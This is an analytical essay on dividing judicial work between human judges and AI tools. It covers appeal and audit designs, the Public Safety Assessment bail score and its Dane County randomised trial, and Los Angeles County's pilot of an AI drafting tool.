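Detection tools give the judge new information. They might find similar cases or predict how an injury will develop, much as an expert witness would. Some developers want to detect lies from a witness's voice or from facial movements too brief for people to notice. Judges are poor at spotting lies, so help would be welcome. But usually nobody can establish what a witness really felt, which leaves very little to test such a tool against. A court that made assessing credibility a separate stage and gave it to a machine would not know the machine's error rate.

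At a higher level of machine involvement, the judge asks about the case in front of her. She might list three facts and ask whether the manufacturer is liable if all three are true. The software answers with legal analysis rather than a list of sources. At the highest level, the software drafts the decision. It could write several drafts and mark the one least likely to be overturned on appeal. These levels overlap. The answer to a precise enough question is most of a draft, and if the judge signs a draft unchanged, it is hard to tell from a decision made by the machine.

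### Why divide the work at all

There is a good argument that a court is safer giving a machine whole tasks than letting it share the judge's tasks. Many scholars take the opposite view, rejecting AI judges but accepting AI assistants because they assume a human who stays in charge will catch the mistakes.

According to the argument, people supervising a machine expect it to fail in the ways a person would, so they miss unusual failures. They are worst at supervising tasks they do poorly themselves, which are the ones they most want help with. Their attention also drifts over time. If a judge ends up accepting the machine's output without checking it, the machine has taken over her decision without anyone's approval. The court probably also tested the tool less strictly than it would have tested a machine judge, because a human was supposed to be watching.

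On this view, the court should break judging into small tasks and consider each one. Formatting a ruling never needed a judge, so a machine can do it once someone has shown that it does the job well. Where human and machine contributions would be too mixed to separate, the court should choose one or the other, even if that means keeping AI out of part of the process.

Giving a stage entirely to a machine rightly puts the burden of proof on the tribunal. If a machine checks the deadlines and nobody checks the machine, the tribunal has to show that the machine can do the job, whereas a tribunal that says the machine only "assists" has to show little. However, the evidence that people supervise machines poorly is too thin to support the argument. Much of it comes from pilots, drivers and doctors, and a judge with two lawyers pointing out her mistakes is in a different position from someone monitoring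 an instrument.

Summarising can also determine the outcome of a case, even though it looks like a small task. Suppose the cleaner's file runs to 40 pages, and on page 31 she mentions that she went home ill after two hours on day 20. The machine's summary includes the dates of her illness, the doctor's letter and the employer's record of a shift on day 20. All of this is true, but the summary omits that she went home early, so the judge refuses the claim without realising there was anything to consider.

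A split in which the machine organises the case and the human judges it is nominal if the machine's summary can settle the outcome. Here the machine settled the case when it left out page 31, because whether two hours count as a shift is the legal question and the summary treated it as a detail. The judge was free to reject everything in the summary, but she couldn't reject an omission she couldn't see.

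The same thing can happen at the lowest level. A scanner that reads "2 hours" as "12 hours" has changed the evidence, and a filter that shows the judge only the employer's and the doctor's documents has left out the claimant's. Errors at one stage carry over into the next, so dividing the work can create new problems even when each side has its own well-tested task, though defenders of a division of labour sometimes deny this. If the people at the next stage have agreed not to review the earlier work, errors will get further than they would if human and machine shared the work.

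What happens when the output is wrong is a better guide than the name of the task. If a template misspells someone's name, that person will be annoyed and ring up. Anyone in the room could spot an error in a live transcript. But a sentence missing from a summary may go unnoticed unless the claimant sees the summary too. The tribunal could easily send the cleaner the same page the judge will read and ask her whether anything important is missing. She is the person most likely to know, though she may not realise that the two hours matter.

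A court can also test whether summarising the files is separate from deciding the case. It could get a second, independent summary of the same files from another system or a clerk, and give the two summaries to different judges. If outcomes differ more between judges who read different summaries than between judges who read the same one, then choosing the summary is part of deciding the case.

### The machine rules and a human hears appeals

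Once a court knows which stages it can separate, it has to put them in order. In the most familiar order, the machine first rules on the whole case. The claimant files her documents and receives the machine's decision, with reasons and a deadline for objecting. The ruling stands unless she objects, in which case a human judge hears the case and can replace the ruling.

For years the standard example of a machine-first court was an Estonian project that never existed, so it has no results to learn from. Crootof opened her 2019 article with it, relying on a magazine report from that March. According to the report, an Estonian team was designing an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000, starting with contract disputes. The AI would analyse documents that the parties uploaded, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. The story spread around the world, but in 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice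 denied that it was developing an AI judge, for small claims or for anything else. The ministry had a much smaller aim, which was to automate steps in court procedure.

We can at least use the invented tribunal to show what such a court would depend on. Its machine decides all 10,000 claims and gets 800 wrong. If 20% of the people affected by those errors appeal, the human judge hears 160 appeals and corrects 90% of the errors, or 144. If 5% of the 9,200 people who received correct decisions also appeal, that adds 460 appeals, and the judge wrongly reverses 10% of those decisions, or 46.

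The tribunal makes 800 − 144 + 46 = 702 errors and requires 620 human hearings. The human would have made 1,000 errors by deciding all 10,000 cases. The appeal system therefore makes fewer errors than either the human or the machine alone, and it needs only about 6% of the human's time.

Although this judge is less accurate than the machine, appeals to her reduce errors because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. In the example, someone with a wrong decision is four times as likely to appeal as someone with a right one, so 26% of the appealed rulings are wrong, compared with 8% of all the machine's rulings. The judge only has to be more accurate than the machine on the appealed cases. If the tribunal sent her 620 claims at random instead, she would get 62 wrong and the machine would have got about 50 wrong, so her involvement would do harm.

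The sorting fails if few of the wronged people appeal. The table varies only the share of wrongly decided claims that reach the judge.

| Share of wrong decisions appealed | Errors corrected | Errors left in total | Human hearings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 360 | 486 | 860 |
| 20% | 144 | 702 | 620 |
| 10% | 72 | 774 | 540 |
| 5% | 36 | 810 | 500 |

At 5%, the tribunal makes more mistakes than it would with no appeals, because the judge overturns 46 correct decisions and corrects only 36 wrong ones. The break-even point is about 6.4%, or 51 of the 800. A tribunal near that point would pay for 500 hearings that barely changed its number of mistakes, though it could still tell the public that anyone can take their case to a human.

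Wronged people might not appeal for many reasons. The cleaner may have started a new job and be unable to take a morning off. She may not understand the letter, or she may assume the computer was right. People who appeal against correct decisions may simply have more time, or a lawyer. Vos relies on the right to challenge a machine's ruling on pensions, but the value of that right depends on how likely claimants are to be able to use it. This makes the tools that support the process quite important. A court chatbot that gives the wrong appeal deadline may seriously harm a claimant, even though it doesn't affect the ruling.

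The 20% is also an average over two kinds of error, because claimants who were paid by mistake don't appeal. Suppose 500 of the 800 errors are wrongful refusals and 300 are wrongful payments. To produce 160 appeals, 32% of the wrongly refused claimants have to appeal. Even if all 500 did, the judge would correct only 450 of the errors, leaving 396 including the 46 new ones. The tribunal could let the benefits agency appeal too, but the agency would first have to find the wrongful payments.

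The judge's 90% success rate may also be too high, because the claims the machine gets wrong could be ones that humans find difficult too. If she corrected only half of the 160, the total would be 766 errors.

### The machine grants and only a human refuses

A tribunal can avoid relying on people to complain by letting the machine approve claims but never refuse them. The machine reads each claim and pays those that clearly qualify. Every other claim goes to a human, who decides it from the beginning and may still pay it.

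Canada's immigration department has used a version of this since a pilot in 2018. Software sorts visitor visa applications and approves the routine ones on eligibility, but an officer still checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant. The software sends all other applications to officers for an ordinary assessment and cannot refuse anyone. The US Social Security Administration uses a milder version for disability claims. A predictive model picks out claims that look very likely to succeed so staff can review them sooner, and a human still makes the award.

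Letting the machine grant claims but leaving refusals to a human is easy to defend, because refusing usually does more harm than granting and a person who is refused has more right to an explanation from a human. But it changes which mistakes the tribunal makes. Suppose the machine would pay 6,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and refuse 4,000, 500 of them wrongly. A human now decides those 4,000 afresh and gets 10% wrong. She refuses 50 of the 500 people who qualify and pays 350 of the 3,500 who don't. With the machine's 300 wrongful payments, that makes 700 errors, 650 of which are wrongful payments.

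That is almost the same total as under the appeal system, but wrongful refusals fall from 500 to 50 and wrongful payments rise from 300 to 650. A benefits minister and a charity for sick workers would judge this result differently. This system also requires 4,000 human decisions, compared with 620 under the appeal system. The machine saves the tribunal work only on the claims it would have paid anyway.

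Letting software approve routine applications and sending the rest to human officers has several weaknesses. An officer who knows that the software did not approve an application already has a hint about its merits, even if the software makes no recommendation. Applicants sent to an officer also wait longer, so if the software sends people from some countries there more often, it can disadvantage them without refusing anyone. No human looks at the approvals, so people who learn what a routine application looks like can write one to get approved. Officers can guard against this by checking a random sample of the approvals.

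### A human rules and a machine looks for errors

A human can also go first, hearing the claim and writing the decision. A machine then compares the decision with the rules or with the rest of the file and flags anything that looks wrong. A human reviews the flagged decisions and changes them or lets them stand.

The Social Security Administration has a tool of this kind, called Insight, for its disability decisions. It reads a draft decision and points out possible faults. For example, a draft might find that the claimant can't stand for long, then say she could do a job that involves standing all day. A tired adjudicator could easily miss that contradiction.

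In the invented tribunal, suppose the machine flags 400 of the human's 1,000 errors and 450 of her 9,000 correct decisions. A second human reviews all 850, corrects 90% of the real errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions. This leaves 1,000 − 360 + 45 = 685 errors. (All these arrangements leave about 700 errors only by coincidence of the invented figures.) The tribunal saves no labour, since it adds 850 reviews, but it makes fewer errors and gives every claimant a human decision from the start.

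The value of a machine audit depends largely on which errors the machine can find. A tool that checks only whether a decision is consistent with itself will pass a ruling that says the cleaner worked on day 20 and therefore loses, because nothing in the ruling contradicts anything else. A language model with the whole file might find page 31 and flag it. One advantage of having the machine check the decision afterwards is that if it misses something, the human's decision stays as it was, whereas the same omission in a summary would have shaped the decision. False alarms take time to review, but they reduce accuracy only if the human gives in to them.

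Whether this is a separate stage depends on timing. If the flag comes after the ruling has gone out, and a different person reviews it, the two people make separate decisions. Insight checks drafts, so the adjudicator sees the flag while she can still change her decision. By the definitions used here, that is closer to blending. She may also learn to write decisions that avoid flags. For example, after seeing the flag about standing, she can fix the contradiction by picking another job, and the claimant will still lose.

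### Which stages people would hand over

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) ran an online survey of 269 people in Lithuania in the early summer of 2021 about automating a judge's work. They divided the work into four stages: information acquisition (gathering, filtering and prioritising material), information analysis (interpreting it and drawing inferences), decision selection (ranking the possible outcomes and choosing one) and decision implementation (carrying out the choice, for instance by writing the ruling). For each stage, respondents chose the level of automation they thought would best ensure a fair verdict, on a five-point scale from fully manual to fully automated.

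About 40% of respondents chose the intermediate level of automation for information acquisition, compared with 17% to 21% for the other stages, where a low level was the most common choice. The difference remained when Barysė and Sarel controlled for age, court experience and trust in legal technology. Analysis, selection and implementation did not differ significantly from one another, so none could be identified as the least fair to automate.

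Lawyers were the exception, marking implementation down by about 0.3 of a point more than other people did. Barysė and Sarel suggest that this may come from experience with human judges, or that lawyers may be protecting the part of the process they are paid to influence. Their sample can't show which explanation is right. They recruited through Facebook groups, a legal news site and a university for older people, among other routes, so the sample doesn't represent Lithuania. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and few respondents could have seen software write a convincing ruling.

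Still, this result is awkward for anyone who wants to follow public opinion, because people were most comfortable with automation at the stage that includes filtering and prioritising, which is where the machine left out page 31. Barysė and Sarel think people may trust it there because they use search engines every day. But search engine users can see that there are more results further down the list, while a summary gives its reader no sign that anything is missing.

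A human review stage may also reassure people even when the review is cursory. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated a machine's decisions as less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human had barely looked at it. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a flawed system seem respectable.

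They tested a shared decision rather than a staged one, so the finding doesn't directly apply to appeals or audits. It does suggest that a court can't use public approval to judge whether a human stage has any effect. People may care more about where the data came from. Crootof cites an older empirical study by Martin and Waldman in which decisions lost legitimacy as the AI's role in them grew, but it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it for other purposes. This would be a reason for the tribunal to ask the cleaner about day 20 before searching for her in anyone else's records.

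## Giving the human judge a machine score

A court that doesn't want to split a case can leave the whole decision with the judge and give her a score from a machine. This advisory score is the most common form of blending. Many American courts use one at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether someone who has just been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. He hasn't been convicted of the charge, so the decision depends largely on a forecast of whether he will return to court and whether the police will arrest him again before trial. The score is meant to improve that forecast.

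One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. In January 2024, it was in use throughout Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey and in some Wisconsin counties, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

### Nine facts and a points table

The PSA requires no interview. A court employee looks up nine facts about the defendant, and a program turns them into points. The facts are his age, whether the current charge is violent, whether he already had a charge pending, and several details of his past convictions, missed court dates and sentences. They do not include race or gender. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a leaflet from the body that promotes the tool, gives the complete points table, so anyone can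 work out a score on paper. However, the same organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from scoring by hand, to avoid mistakes.

A hypothetical 22-year-old defendant is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and he missed one court date last year. The PSA gives him points for three separate risks.

| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
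|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

If the police had arrested him just after his 23rd birthday, his score for a new arrest would have been 4 instead of 5. Without the pending charge, which nobody has proved, it would have been 3.

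The formula is a sum, which limits what it can take into account. A pending charge adds three points whether it is for stealing a bicycle or burning down a house. A missed court date counts the same whether the defendant fled or was in hospital. The sum leaves out his job, his family and the police officer's account of the shoplifting.

A score calculated as a short sum also has advantages. The defence lawyer can check every point, because the rules require each report to show the defendant's result on all nine factors. Two people with the same record always get the same score. This is a very pure form of codified justice, although so far it covers only the forecast.

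The forecasts are not very accurate. In Pierce County, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports an AUC of 0.61 for new arrests and 0.66 for new violent arrests, with a slightly lower figure for missed court dates. An AUC of 0.61 means that if we pick at random one released defendant who was arrested again and one who wasn't, the one who was arrested again has the higher score about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. Tossing a coin would achieve 50%. The organisation calls these figures typical for pretrial tools. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Policy Research Associates found that the scores did a fair job of predicting new arrests but did not distinguish people who were likely to miss court from those who weren't.

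The designers also lacked data that more computing power couldn't have supplied. They collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says that only about half were usable. In the others, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed his court date, so the formula is based on defendants whom a judge was willing to release.

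### Turning a forecast into a recommendation

A judge can't decide what to do with the shoplifter from a score of 5 out of 6 alone. So before a court starts using the PSA, local officials draw up a grid that matches combinations of scores to recommendations, such as release without payment or cash bail. Many places call this grid the Decision Making Framework, and the PSA's promoters now call it a Release Conditions Matrix. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), the court, prosecutors, public defenders and others choose the recommendations together, and their choices usually reflect local policy, state law and what the county can afford. The same 22-year-old with the same scores could therefore get a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in the next.

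The same sheet gives the judge a score, which is a prediction from national data, and a recommendation, which is a local compromise about how much risk to tolerate. The rules forbid courts from combining the three scores into one, presumably so that a judge can see which risk is high, but the grid combines them into a single recommendation.

The judge may accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

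Even with a perfect forecast, the judge would still have to work out whether bail would help. The PSA estimates what a defendant will do if the court releases him without bail, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that this doesn't show what he would do if the court intervened. Some people will behave well, or get into trouble, whether or not the court sets bail. Bail prevents offences only by people it would deter, and it may make matters worse for a few. Suppose the shoplifter missed his last court date because he forgot it. The missed date raises his score, but demanding $500 from him won't help him remember the next one, and a text message might.

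### The trial in Dane County

Studies of accuracy test whether a score's predictions come true. They can't show whether judges decide better when they see the score, because a judge might already know the information it provides or might ignore it. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this in an experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that they believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges in the criminal justice system.

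The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the hearing officer and both lawyers received a printout with the scores, the history behind them and the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, they received no printout. The trial therefore randomised cases rather than judges, and the same officer heard cases with and without the printout.

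In Dane County this officer is called a Commissioner. He chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which keeps him in jail until he pays a set sum. Whether or not he had the printout, he could read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and he heard from a prosecutor and usually a public defender. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, watched some of the hearings and reported that they typically lasted three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon.

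In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the Commissioner's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first year. They could include the odd-numbered cases too, because court staff calculated the scores for everyone.

| PSA recommendation and decision | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
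| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, decision signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, decision cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The Commissioner's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when he had the printout and in 70% when he did not, so the score changed the answer in only a small share of hearings. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge is deferring to the score unless the court knows how often the judge would have agreed without seeing it.

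The score changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but not how many. When the recommendation was cash bail, the Commissioner imposed it in 43% of cases when he didn't have the printout and 52% when he did. When the recommendation was a signature bond, he granted one slightly more often with the printout. These shifts cancelled out, and by coincidence each half of the trial ended with exactly 705 signature bonds.

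Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if it requires cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or grants a signature bond to someone who then misses court or gets arrested. By this standard, they found no significant difference between decisions made with the score and those made without it. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving decisions to the Commissioner, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who didn't need the incentive. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants.

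How much worse the formula did depends on how a court weighs an unnecessary demand for cash against a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. For missed court dates, the Commissioner alone did clearly better than the formula alone only if the first mistake was at least 1.63 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, it was unclear from the data which was better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the nine PSA factors to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the Commissioner. But Llama 3 is far behind the models of 2026 and had only those nine factors, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would decide with the whole file.

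These were early figures, which the researchers presented mainly to illustrate their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gave the final results, after defendants had been followed for two years. The Commissioner's decisions had again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who, like the shoplifter, scored 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the Commissioner had the printout and 58% when he didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

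Nothing that the county hoped to improve got better. The police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offense in cases with the printout and 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The printout seems to have done no harm, though critics had feared it would do a lot.

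### Why better information might change nothing

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people badly in Dane County, where defendants with quite different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail has little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on low cash bail, and that the other 95% would act the same whichever the Commissioner chose.

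The second explanation, if right, would be enough by itself. Among 100 defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, the printout moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail would deter 5% of those 13, the change would prevent less than one incident. A much better score could help the Commissioner find the few whom bail would deter, but he could still affect only about five people in every 100. A court should probably find out whether a decision makes any difference before buying a better forecast for it.

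The trial's design may also have hidden some of the effect. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the great majority of the hearings, told Greiner and colleagues that he had become better at partly guessing the scores when he had no printout. If so, the scores influenced decisions in both halves of the trial, and comparing the halves understates their effect. But he knew he couldn't be sure of these guesses, because the staff who prepared the printouts had searched more databases than he could.

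That extra searching complicates the result in another way. The printout listed the defendant's missed court dates and pending cases, and Hanson said that the prosecutor didn't always know about a pending case. He checked for pending cases before he looked at the score for new arrests. So when the printout changed his mind, the cause may have been a fact that a diligent clerk could have found, rather than the score a machine calculated from it. To separate the two, a court would have to give some judges the history alone and others the history with the score.

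Hanson liked the tool and believed it had improved his decisions. In December 2019, before anyone had results to share, a researcher asked him what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. He replied, "I'd be astonished." There is no reason to think he was careless or insincere. A Commissioner rarely learns what would have happened if he had decided differently, so he has no good way to tell whether a tool is helping. Courts that evaluate a score by asking judges whether it is useful will tend to get a favourable answer.

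In the first-year data, Greiner and colleagues found one clear change. The types and amounts of bail varied much less when the Commissioner had the printout. A court that mainly wants people with similar records to get similar treatment could count this as a success, even if crime did not fall. A supporter of equitable justice would want to know which differences between defendants no longer affected bail.

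In the early data, Imai and colleagues also found weak evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, and stricter for men with high scores. The formula doesn't use gender, so any such effect must have come from how the Commissioner used the score. This possibility shows why testing a formula for bias doesn't settle whether the decisions made with it are biased.

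These results all come from one county, mostly one Commissioner and one simple formula, and judges elsewhere may use the same tool very differently. The recommendations in Dane County were harsher than the Commissioner's decisions, but *Triage Score* reports that the judge in a Utah trial was generally harsher than the recommendations.

### Evidence from courts that didn't randomise

Few courts will randomize who gets a score, so most evidence comes from what happens when a court adopts one. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment all at once. People arrested just before the change were probably much like people arrested just after it, so a sudden jump in decisions would suggest that the policy caused it.

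Release without a cash payment jumped by 6.5%, and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Violent crime by people awaiting trial didn't increase, though some evidence suggested that non-violent crime did. The changes in release and detention lasted no more than two months.

This design has weaknesses that a randomised trial avoids. Anything else that changed on the same night would look like an effect of the score. The comparison also becomes less reliable each week, because arrests and court staff change for other reasons. And it measures the effect of the whole policy, including the training and attention that come with it, so it can't isolate how a judge uses the score.

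Other researchers have used cutoffs within a score. Defendants with six and seven points are nearly alike, so if they get different labels and judges treat them very differently, the label is probably the reason. Ben-Michael and colleagues place Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, and Stevenson and Doleac's work on risk assessment, among those that use cutoffs or the gradual introduction of a tool. Studies like these can show that a label influences judges, but they reveal much less about defendants far from the cutoff, and the label a judge responds to may be good or bad advice.

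The cases where judges reject a score are the most informative about whether they add anything to it. A judge who overrides a recommendation may have information that the formula doesn't use, such as what the police officer saw, or she may be acting on a hunch. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study these overrides to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Many overrides are hard to evaluate, though. If the judge releases someone against the recommendation, the court finds out whether he comes back, but if she demands bail against the recommendation, the court never learns how he would have behaved without bail.

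Ben-Michael and colleagues asked the same question in Dane County, where randomisation makes it easier to answer. They found no sign that seeing the score made the Commissioner better at choosing when to override it. This is discouraging, because human discretion is the main safeguard in an advisory system. His overrides still had some value, since following every recommendation would have done worse.

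### Showing the score before or after the judge decides

A court has to choose when the judge sees the machine's score. If she sees it first, it may draw her attention to something she would have missed, but it may also anchor her own estimate, pulling it towards the score. If she makes a provisional decision first, she has an independent view to compare with the score and can re-examine the case if they disagree. The risk is that she will defend what she has already written instead.

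In the invented tribunal, the human gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong and the machine gets 800 wrong. If they both get the same 300 claims wrong, the human makes 700 mistakes that the machine avoids and the machine makes 500 that she avoids, so they disagree on 1,200 claims.

Suppose the human decides first, then sees the machine's answer and reconsiders those 1,200 cases. If she corrects 60% of her mistakes and abandons 20% of her right answers, the tribunal makes 300 + 280 + 100 = 680 errors, fewer than either would make alone. If she changes only 10% of her answers, right or wrong, the total is 980, only slightly fewer than she would make alone.

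Suppose she now sees the machine's answer first and it anchors her. On the 1,200 claims where she would have disagreed with the machine, she accepts its answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She keeps 140 of her own mistakes and adopts 400 of the machine's. With the 300 mistakes they share, the total is 840, which is fewer than she would make alone but more than the machine would.

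These totals depend on my invented percentages, of course, and other percentages would favour showing the score first.

The judge needs to tell good advice from bad, and she seems more likely to do so if she has already worked through the claim herself.

The Dane County trial can't settle the question because it varied whether the Commissioner got the printout, not when he got it. He had usually read the charges and the police account before the hearing, and then reread them alongside the printout. By then he had probably begun to form a view without committing to it.

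Asking for a provisional decision takes time, and a hearing of three to seven minutes has little to spare. The tribunal could more easily make time for it, since the human would reconsider only 12% of the claims. A bail court could try a quicker version by dividing the printout. The judge would get the defendant's history at the start, note what she was inclined to do, and only then see the score and the recommendation. This would give her the facts when they were most useful and let the court record how often she changed her mind after seeing the score.

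A general written warning that the score has limits gives a judge little help in resisting anchoring, because she can't tell from it whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. Hanson didn't need a warning to be sceptical. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude, and he suspected that the recommendations came more from a debate about community standards than from evidence. Another Dane County judge, Nicholas McNamara, largely ignored the flag because he didn't know how it was calculated.

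A warning with local figures would probably be more useful. If the printout showed how often people with each score had actually missed court in Dane County, a judge would see that the rates were similar across scores and could give the score less weight. She would also see when most people with a high score had still come back to court. The warning would have to be tested like the score, since judges may stop reading a paragraph that appears on every printout.

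### Signs that an advisory score is failing

An advisory score can treat two groups identically and still lead to unequal decisions, because judges choose when to follow it. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, but a judge requires cash bail from 30 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones. An audit of the formula would not reveal this disparity. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports a finding by the Data Collaborative for Justice that New York City judges don't follow their assessment tool's recommendations and aren't consistent across races. A racial gap in overrides doesn't prove prejudice, since the cases may differ in ways the score omits, but a court should have to investigate the reason.

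Wealth can affect who stays in jail even when the judge follows the advice exactly. If two defendants with the same score both get bail of $500, only the one who has $500 goes home. The PSA contains no information about money, so the judge can't tell from it that a sum she considers small will keep someone in jail. Dane County's printout mostly moved high-scoring defendants into this range of low cash bail. The total number of days in jail didn't change significantly, but the effect could have been very different for people with savings and people without.

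Judges' use of a score can also fade, as the changes in Travis County did within two months. They may lose interest or find that they rarely learn anything new from it. Even in Dane County, where the Commissioner routinely consulted the printout, few of the judges who later reviewed bail chose to look at it. A court that measures a score's effect only in the first weeks may pay for years for a score that judges no longer read.

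The opposite failure is that the score turns into the decision. When a prosecutor in Dane County departed from the recommendation, the Commissioner would ask why. The question was sensible and probably improved some arguments. But if only departures need a reason, the recommendation becomes the default, and a busy lawyer or judge will find it easier to follow it.

PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The defendant went home without paying. Using a score to break a tie is reasonable, but in a court that hears up to 40 people in an afternoon, many cases can look close.

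## Giving the human judge a machine-written draft

A score gives the judge one item to weigh, but a machine draft gives her a whole ruling, with the facts, an interpretation of the law and an explanation of the result. In the cleaner's case, the score might be a 30% chance that the claimant qualifies, and the judge would still have to find out what happened on day 20 and decide whether it mattered. In a draft, she would read that the claimant worked on day 20, that the law requires four unbroken weeks, and that the claim therefore fails. She can reject the score just by deciding otherwise, but to reject the draft she has to find where it went wrong and then write her own reasons, which takes much longer than signing it.

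The judge is most likely to overlook the sentence "the claimant worked on day 20", which reads like a plain fact but settles the legal question.

The judge can check a draft line by line against the file, which is an advantage over a score. Whether she will depends on how much time she has and what she has read beforehand.

### From the filing to the signed order

Learned Hand, an American company that makes AI software for courts, says that after the user uploads the case materials, its software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the dispute, drafts a document and then verifies the citations. The table uses the example of a motion for summary judgment, which is a request for a court to decide a civil case without a trial because the important facts are not really in dispute.

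| Step | Who does it | Can the judge still form an independent view? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the motion and evidence | The parties | Yes, if she reads the papers now |
| Organising and summarising the record | Software | Yes, if she opens the originals as well |
| Research and analysis | Software | Yes, if she hasn't seen its conclusion |
| Drafting and checking citations | Software | Yes, if she hasn't opened the draft |
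| Reviewing and editing | Judge | Only in response to the draft |
| Hearing | Judge and parties | Partly, if a party shows her something new |
| Signing the order | Judge | She can still change her mind, but rarely has a new reason to |

The judge's independence depends on when she opens the draft. The software can finish its work before she has read anything, so a court that wants her to think first has to build in a pause before she opens it.

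The judge still needs that pause even when software checks the citations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Learned Hand's software checks whether the facts and the cited cases match in every sentence of a draft order, and it links to the sources so the judge can look for herself. This should catch most invented precedents. But it would pass the draft about the cleaner, because the shift record does show her clocking in on day 20, and the sentence from page 31 that the draft left out has no citation to check.

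The hearing offers better protection against omissions in the draft. California judges often show the parties a tentative ruling beforehand. The lawyer for the side it goes against then has a strong incentive to look for what it left out, though a claimant without a lawyer may not know where to look.

### The pilot in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026, it gave half a dozen civil judges and their research attorneys (court lawyers who prepare cases for judges) access to an AI tool called Learned Hand. They use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. The pilot costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Judges must "review and edit" a draft before adopting it.

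It is unclear whether the software has been used on live cases. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, described judges using it to help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told the news organisation CalMatters, which reported on the pilot in May 2026, that the tests covered only motions the court had already decided, and that the court was months, if not years, from putting such a tool into use. The contract allows tests on live cases. These accounts are compatible if the judges are redrafting old rulings, but a duty to edit drafts before adopting them suggests that someone expected judges to adopt some.

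The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate (wills and estates) divisions. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which republished the CalMatters report, says the contract covers criminal motions to suppress, which ask the judge to exclude evidence from a trial, and motions for post-conviction relief, which ask the court to reopen a conviction or sentence. Slayton says the software will stay in the civil division until the court's leaders are comfortable with it.

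Some judges already worry about how the tool might be used next. At a lunch in March, the two judges who lead the criminal branch told colleagues that it could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe racial bias affected. One judge who was there took this to mean it would draft tentative decisions on whether a petition should proceed. Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, both deny any plan to do this, though the contract would permit it. Drafts would be particularly inappropriate for these petitions because prisoners file them on their own, and the court appoints a lawyer only if it sees merit in the case. A draft refusal would therefore reach the judge before the prisoner had a lawyer to argue against it.

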